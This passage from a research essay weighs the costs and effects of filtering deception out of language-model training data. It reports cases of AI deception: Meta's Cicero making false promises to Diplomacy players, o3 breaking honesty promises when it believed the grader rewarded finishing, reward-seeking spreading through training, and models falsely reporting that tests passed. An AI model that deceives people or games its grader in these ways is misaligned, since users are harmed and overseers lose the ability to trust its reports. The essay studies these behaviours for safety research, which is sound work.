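Sokota and colleagues expect the approach to work for many problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Games are easy to simulate because the rules list every legal move and the score shows who won. An accounts office is much harder to simulate. A developer could have a second language model play the clerk, but if that model had also learned from a deception-free corpus, it would pay every invoice, so the first model would learn only crude fraud, at least until the clerk started learning too.

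### Robots that lit up in the wrong place

Deception can also evolve in something much simpler than a poker program. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated robots whose control networks had just 30 connections. Groups of ten searched an arena containing food and poison. Both gave off red light, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could also emit blue light that others could see. At most eight could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food might lose its own place.

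The researchers started with random networks and ran 500 generations of selection, mutation and recombination. They used groups of either identical or unrelated robots, and selected either the best individuals or the best groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times. When they selected the best groups of identical robots, useful signals evolved. Robots lit up mostly near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and mostly near the poison in the other 8.

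Unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved to deceive. In all 20 runs they tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 runs other robots still tended to approach the light. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

At first the robots flashed their blue lights at random, but as they gathered around the food, more of the light came from there. Approaching blue light so helped a robot find food, which is probably why the robots came to do it. A robot could then gain by lighting up away from the food.

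In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed the same kind of competition more closely. The light revealed most about the food in generation 16, and the robots then increasingly stayed dark while feeding. By the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near food, though 11.2% still lit up there more than half the time. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so the robots gained less by staying dark. Staying dark is secrecy rather than deception, but it arose from the same conflict of interest.

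### Did Cicero lie?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played the game online against people and scored more than twice their average over 40 games. Meta trained Cicero's language model on internet text and then on records of human games, more than 40,000 of which included dialogue. It trained a separate planning component partly through self-play.

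Meta's developers tried to make Cicero honest by having it write messages that matched the moves it was planning for the current turn. They described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them suggested that apparent betrayals were changes of mind.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in 2023 after reading the game transcripts. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea. It then promised England its support there, and afterwards told Germany that England believed the promise. Since the plan to attack came first, a change of mind is a poor explanation. Meta's rule covered only Cicero's plan at the moment of writing, so it is just possible that Cicero complied by dropping the plan before writing to England and taking it up again afterwards. Even then, England would have been wrong about what France was going to do, to France's advantage.

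Cicero is poor evidence that a model can invent deception without human examples. In another game, it explained an absence by mentioning a girlfriend, which self-play would not have taught it. The false promise could have come from human dialogue, planning to win, or both.

### What a model could infer or look up

Even if every document about deception were removed, the corpus would still describe people who act on mistaken beliefs, believe what others tell them, and want things they don't have. Together these facts imply that a false statement can sometimes get you what you want. The corpus would also still contain a lot of code that checks signatures, which makes sense only if someone might forge one. A real filter would also miss some documents, and a model could learn from those, as GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in English web pages.

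Models can sometimes connect facts from separate documents. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models further on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The models could then identify the city as Paris, although no document had named it. Smaller models were less reliable, especially when the hidden pattern was complicated. But these models had already learned about Paris and only had to match the city to it. A model trained without any text about lying would have to form the concept first, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model can do that.

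A model may also be able to infer that fraud is possible but not think of it when an invoice arrives. The agents in *ScamWorld* had read about scams and still paid some scammers.

Telling the model directly is much easier, as EleutherAI's researchers did when they gave their filtered models passages on dangerous biology. A firm could put a page about invoice fraud in its model's instructions, and a criminal could supply a page on how to commit it. The criminal has the advantage of already knowing which trick they want to use, while the firm has to anticipate it. Access to a search engine doesn't help the firm much, because the model has to detect something suspicious before it will search.

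Further training would restore the knowledge more permanently. EleutherAI's filtered models resisted relearning dangerous biology even when trained on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, whereas the protein models relearned viral sequences with little training. It isn't clear which case deception would resemble. A language model that already understands false beliefs might need only a few examples to learn the basic idea of deception, but many more to learn how particular frauds work.

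### When deception earns a reward

Dearnaley argues in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* that models mostly copy deceit from people, but accepts that a model could reinvent it during later training. Reinventing it should take longer, because the model would have to build the whole behaviour instead of reusing parts it already had. Its early attempts should also be clumsy, and so easier for developers to catch. If this is right, filtering would at least delay deceit.

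Others doubt that any capable model could stay ignorant of deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) argue in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that models gain the ability to deceive as they become more capable, even if no training signal selects for it. But the models they cite were trained on text about deception, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a liar will say next. Their evidence therefore doesn't show what a capable model would learn from honest text.

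A model is most likely to reinvent deception during reward training. An automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this teaches a model to do what the grader rewards even when the model's developers want something else. The study uses an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reward training without safety training.

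They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
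|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied the odds that the model broke its promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. The later version had broken the promise about as often (roughly 87% of the time) before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. They showed that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

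The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, not how AI models respond, so the copies had to work out how to use the information. But o3 had learned from ordinary text, which contains many broken promises. Reward may only have made existing behaviour more frequent, as Dearnaley would expect.

Reward can spread a behaviour without anyone intending it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a small simulation in which a trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany reward, even though the reward depends on something else. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts very rare.

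For example, suppose a model practises 50 kinds of task 20 times each, and a strategy's weight grows by 1% each time it works. A trick that works on only one kind of task grows by a factor of 1.01²⁰, or about 1.2. Guessing what the grader wants works on all 50 kinds, so it grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and would overtake the trick even if it started out 10,000 times rarer.

A filter that reduced the starting weight to exactly zero would prevent this, since multiplying zero always gives zero. But a model trained only on honest text will still make mistakes. It might wrongly report that a program has passed all its tests, and if the grader accepts the report, training will strengthen whatever produced it. The robots' deception probably began similarly, with random flashes.

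The strategies a model starts with could still affect whether it learns to deceive. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are already common tend to gain most from reward training. If honest strategies start out much more common than deceptive ones and the grader is hard to fool, deception may never become common. A filter would therefore help most when later training is short or the grading is good.

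### Strategies can come back, but facts can't

Poker programs can rediscover bluffing because the rules determine how much a player should bluff. But a model couldn't work out which orchid smells like which wasp from the rules of a game or from general reasoning.

| Knowledge removed | How a model might recover it |
|---|---|
| How often to bluff | By practising, once it has the rules |
| Why a forger defeats an ordinary check digit | By reasoning, once it considers that forgers might exist |
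| How often people believe lies | By observing people or reading about them |
| Which insects an orchid deceives | By reading about them or from field observations |
| What Garbo told the Germans | Only from historical records |

Self-play is limited because it doesn't teach a model how people behave. The poker program Pluribus uses a fixed strategy and doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits, but a successful fraudster needs to know which requests an accounts clerk will find normal. A model couldn't learn that by playing against copies of itself. It could learn by trial and error with real clerks, but its developers would presumably try to stop it.

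Relearning deception might therefore restore more of the danger than of the usefulness. A deceiver can succeed with one trick that works, and a model may be able to find one through reward alone. Auditors, biologists and historians need to know about many particular deceptions, and the model could recover most of these only by reading the kind of text that the filter removed.

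## What would each removal cost, and which would do the most damage?

A developer who had trained a model on a deception-free corpus would probably check for damage with a standard test such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Suppose that three of them, say computer security, security studies and accounting, fell from 70% to the 25% expected from guessing, while the other 54 stayed the same. The average would drop by only

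3 × (70 − 25) / 57 = 2.4 points.

Tice and colleagues trained models on extra examples of well-behaved AIs, saw average drops of 2 to 4 points, and called the effect on general ability minor. By that standard, a model could lose three whole subjects and still look almost undamaged. EleutherAI reduced this problem by leaving four biology subjects out of its MMLU average and reporting school and college biology separately. This would be harder to do for deception because the relevant questions are scattered across many subjects.

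The damage therefore has to be estimated field by field. No experiment has measured it, so all the scores below are judgements based on what each field would lose.

### Four judgements about each field

The cost of losing part of a field depends on four things:

- **Core-dependent share (c):** how much of the field's knowledge cannot be stated without a possible deceiver.
- **Lasting share (k):** how much of that loss would remain after the model had reasoned, practised or read a helpful page in its prompt.
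- **Reach (r):** how much other abilities draw on the field, from 0 to 10.
- **Practical use (u):** how much everyday work relies on the field's core-dependent part, from 0 to 10.

They combine as

cost = c × k × (r + u)/2 × 10,

which gives each field a score between 0 and 100. The shares multiply because a loss that the model can fully rebuild costs nothing, however useful the knowledge. Reach and practical use are averaged because a field can matter for either reason. Each entry in the table gives a low, a middle and a high judgement.

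| Field | Core-dependent share (%) | Lasting share (%) | Reach | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory and economics | 10, 20, 35 | 20, 40, 60 | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 7 |
| Cryptography and security | 35, 50, 65 | 40, 60, 80 | 2, 3, 5 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Biology | 1, 3, 5 | 60, 80, 90 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Fraud and scientific method | 25, 40, 60 | 50, 70, 85 | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 8, 9 |
| Military history | 5, 10, 20 | 80, 90, 95 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 |
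| Minds and stories | 10, 25, 40 | 30, 50, 70 | 7, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 8 |

For cryptography and security, the middle judgements give 0.5 × 0.6 × (3 + 9)/2 × 10 = 18.

The lasting shares are the hardest to judge, partly because a developer could train the model on the missing text later. Rathi and Radford think this would be reasonably efficient, so a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users one with the knowledge restored. But restoring knowledge late may not work as well as including it from the start. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared models whose pretraining data included a small share of specialised text throughout with models given that text only in later training. Both kinds received the later training, and the models given the text early did better in all three subjects tested. For this reason, none of the middle judgements puts recovery above 60%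 of what a model lost.

### The estimates

Full removal deletes all of a field's core-dependent knowledge. The other removals delete only part of it, and the shares are again judgements:

- **AI-only removal** deletes about 1% in security, and 1% in minds and stories, where the villain is sometimes a computer. It deletes almost nothing elsewhere.
- **Lies removal** deletes 15% in fraud and 10% in security, history, and minds and stories. It leaves the explanations in place, but the experiments on toxic text suggest that models also need examples. No theorem or orchid is a lying text, so game theory and biology lose nothing.
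- **Methods removal** deletes 80% in game theory and biology, where explaining the result usually means explaining how the deception works. It deletes 70% in security and in minds and stories. In fraud and history it deletes 50%, because signs of fraud and the mistaken beliefs of generals can often stay.

The table applies these shares to the middle judgements. The last column shows the loss from full removal when all four judgements about a field are low and when all four are high.

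| Field | AI-only | Lies | Methods | Full | Full, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and security | 0.2 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 18.0 | 7–39 |
| Fraud and scientific method | 0 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 5–33 |
| Minds and stories | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 2–25 |
| Game theory and economics | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.5–13 |
| Military history | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1–1.4 |
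| **Total** | **0.3** | **5** | **31** | **49** | **15–119** |

The totals are useful only for comparing removals. A total of 49 doesn't mean that the model loses 49% of anything.

### Why security and fraud come first

Security ranks first because about half of it depends on a possible deceiver, and people use that half constantly, for example in every online payment. The middle score for lasting loss is only 60% because a model that had once considered forgers could work out much of the rest.

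Fraud detection is so close behind that the order of the two means little. They would tie if the core-dependent share of fraud and scientific method were 47% instead of 40%. The share is only 40% because the row includes blinded trials, checks for impossible averages and Benford's law, which would be worth teaching even if everyone were honest.

Removing minds and stories would arguably do the most damage, because almost any conversation requires some idea of what other people believe. Some evidence supports this. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that language models' ability to track beliefs is linked to their ability to work out what a speaker means. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024), researchers made a model unlearn one kind of training text at a time. The model scored 46.7 on a test of common sense after unlearning books, against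 64.0 after economics and 63.6 after computer science. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the three scores were almost the same (38.4, 38.5 and 38.8), so a developer who looked only at those tasks would have missed the difference.

However, books teach much more than deception. On a test about social situations, a model scored 43.3 after unlearning books, only about two points lower than after unlearning economics or computer science. *Stacked from One* (2026) also found that a model predicted text less well without a large collection of books, and suggests that the quality of the writing is the reason. A model can probably also learn a lot about false beliefs from text that contains no deceivers. For these reasons, minds and stories have the highest reach but a core-dependent share of only 25%.

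This share assumes a precise filter. If a document filter, which deletes whole plays and novels, removed 48% of what the corpus teaches about minds, and half of that loss lasted, the cost would be

0.48 × 0.5 × 7.5 × 10 = 18,

the same as for security. A loss that large isn't absurd for a filter that would delete ten of Shakespeare's fourteen comedies. But the corpus also contains diaries, news reports and advice columns, and many of them would survive.

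Game theory loses important results, but its arguments are short and a capable model could reconstruct many of them. A model could recover very little of what military history loses, but most military history doesn't concern deception, and few tasks outside the field need it. Biology comes last because only a few per cent of it is core-dependent. It would still come last if all four judgements about it were high and those about the other fields stayed in the middle.

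### Does the ranking survive different weights?

The formula gives reach and practical use equal weight, but that choice depends on what the model is for. A developer who cares mainly about general ability could count only reach, while one who wants a model to defend a bank could count only practical use. A historian or biologist might ignore both and measure how much of each field's knowledge is permanently lost, which is c × k. The table ranks the fields under full removal in each case.

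| Field | Equal weights | Reach only | Practical use only | Share of knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and security | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud and scientific method | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Minds and stories | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Game theory and economics | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Military history | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Biology | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The same three fields always rank highest, but their order changes. If only reach counts, minds and stories rank first with 11.3 points to security's 9.0. If only practical use counts, security scores 27 and fraud 22.4, far ahead of minds and stories at 7.5.

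The last column treats losing a tenth of a small field as no worse than losing a tenth of a large one. Counting facts instead would move history and biology up the ranking, because both fields are enormous. Security permanently loses 30% of its knowledge, history 9% and biology 2.4%. History would lose as many facts as security if it were 3.3 times as large, and biology would if it were 12.5 times as large. Both are quite possible, given how many wars and species there are. So biology is sure to rank last only if facts have to be useful for something else to count. Someone who values a complete record of the world could reasonably put biology or history first.

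Changing the judgements can affect the ranking more than changing the weights. With all four judgements at their high values, game theory would score 13 and overtake minds and stories, if those stayed at their middle values. That would require a model to be bad at rebuilding short mathematical arguments, which seems unlikely given how good current models are at mathematics.

### The jump from lies to methods

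The total rises by about 5 points from AI-only to lies removal, by 26 from lies to methods, and by 18 from methods to full. The largest increase comes when a developer deletes explanations of how deception works as well as deceptive text. At the midpoints of the earlier estimates, methods removal deletes about twice as much text as lies removal but does almost six times the damage. A model can learn something from a journalist's account of one scam that it would struggle to learn from a hundred unlabeled scam emails.

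This result depends on how much methods removal deletes. In the middle estimate, it accounts for about 63% of the core-dependent loss. If it accounted for less than about 55%, the step from methods removal to full removal would be the largest. A filter might stay below that threshold if it could delete instructions for committing a fraud and keep advice on detecting one, but the two often appear in the same sentence.

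AI-only removal looks almost free because its main cost, weaker reasoning about AI, falls outside the six fields. Alignment research, for example, is full of possible deceivers. Suppose that 30% of that research is core-dependent, 60% of the loss lasts, its reach is 2 and its practical use is 5. The same formula gives

0.3 × 0.6 × 3.5 × 10 = 6.3.

That would bring AI-only removal to between 6 and 7 points, slightly more than lies removal, but these estimates are too rough to rank the two. A narrower version that removed only details of particular tests and monitoring methods would do less damage.

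The removals that do less damage may also achieve less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. EleutherAI likewise suspects that it works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. Lies removal is aimed mostly at a tendency, so a developer might give up only 5 points and still get a model that flatters its users. Methods removal is more likely to work because it also targets precise knowledge, but an accounts clerk needs much of that knowledge.

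### What would it cost to read the whole corpus?

A developer has to search the corpus for deceptive text before deleting it. Clarke estimated that it would cost $187,500, or 4.3% of the cost of training GPT-3, for a commercial model to read 500 billion tokens and write the same number. At the prices Clarke used, the reading costs $37,500 and the writing $150,000. A developer who deletes deceptive text instead of rewriting it pays for little more than the reading, which is about 0.9% of the training cost. This is close to EleutherAI's figure. Its classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model.

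EleutherAI reduced the computation by first running a simple search for blocklisted words, which cleared more than 91% of the documents. The classifier had to process only the rest. This wouldn't work for deception, because deceivers use ordinary words. If EleutherAI's classifier had processed every document, its share of the computation would have been about twelve times as large, or 10%. The true figure would probably be somewhat lower, because long documents are more likely to contain the two listed words needed to be flagged, so the flagged documents were probably longer than average.

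A small classifier may also be too weak for the job. Chen and colleagues found that their best classifier on artificial documents took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller one. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their medical labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by deleting more text and training a larger model, but this did some harm to the model's other abilities. Their original labels also relied on models far more capable than the ones they were training, and a company training the world's most capable model would have no such model to use.

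Experts are another expense. EleutherAI trained its classifier partly on documents that experts had labelled, and its researchers cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the weapons-related documents and test questions they used. A deception filter would need labels from auditors, cryptographers, biologists and historians, who would have to agree on what counts as deception.

Even so, a 10% cost wouldn't stop a large AI company that thought the filter would make its model much safer. The filter's errors are a more serious problem, because the model loses knowledge and the company may not notice.

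### Who decides what counts as a lie?

Developers can use the tools that remove deception from a corpus to remove other material too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods could help governments and companies censor information and manipulate people. Of the methods they compare, pretraining filters are the hardest to misuse, because whoever controls the filter must also be able to train a large model. But filters also change the model most deeply, because it can't provide a fact it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

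Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese AI companies already remove "problematic" information before training and compile lists of political keywords. Censorship can also affect models whose developers didn't intend it. Researchers have found that Western models withhold some information when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censorship has shaped the Chinese text available for training.

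Deception is a convenient target for a censor because governments disagree about what counts as propaganda, whereas they mostly agree on what a chemical weapon is. To filter out lies, someone has to decide which reports are false, and an authoritarian government would include its critics' reports. Methods removal or full removal could suit such a government even better, because both would delete explanations of how governments mislead their citizens and make the model worse at recognising official propaganda.

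This objection has good replies. A government that wants to control AI can simply ban foreign models, and censors were using keyword lists long before anyone proposed a deception filter. In democracies, courts and laws limit what governments can demand. Ball and Hackemann discuss these points and don't want alignment research to stop. They recommend that developers show their training data and methods to independent auditors, that researchers build tests for suppressed information, and that users have a choice of competing models.

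Keyword lists work best on names and events. Ball and Hackemann point out that filters based on language models can also remove abstract concepts and viewpoints, and a good deception filter would have to do that. Publishing it would therefore give censors a more useful tool than another keyword list, but keeping it secret would make it harder for outsiders to check what it removes.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent developers tend not to publish their filters. They also tried seven filters on samples of web text. A list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women but only 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. A filter meant to select well-written text removed more of the mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). A deception filter could have similar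 side effects, such as deleting a lot of ordinary writing about Nigeria because so many pages about email fraud mention the country.
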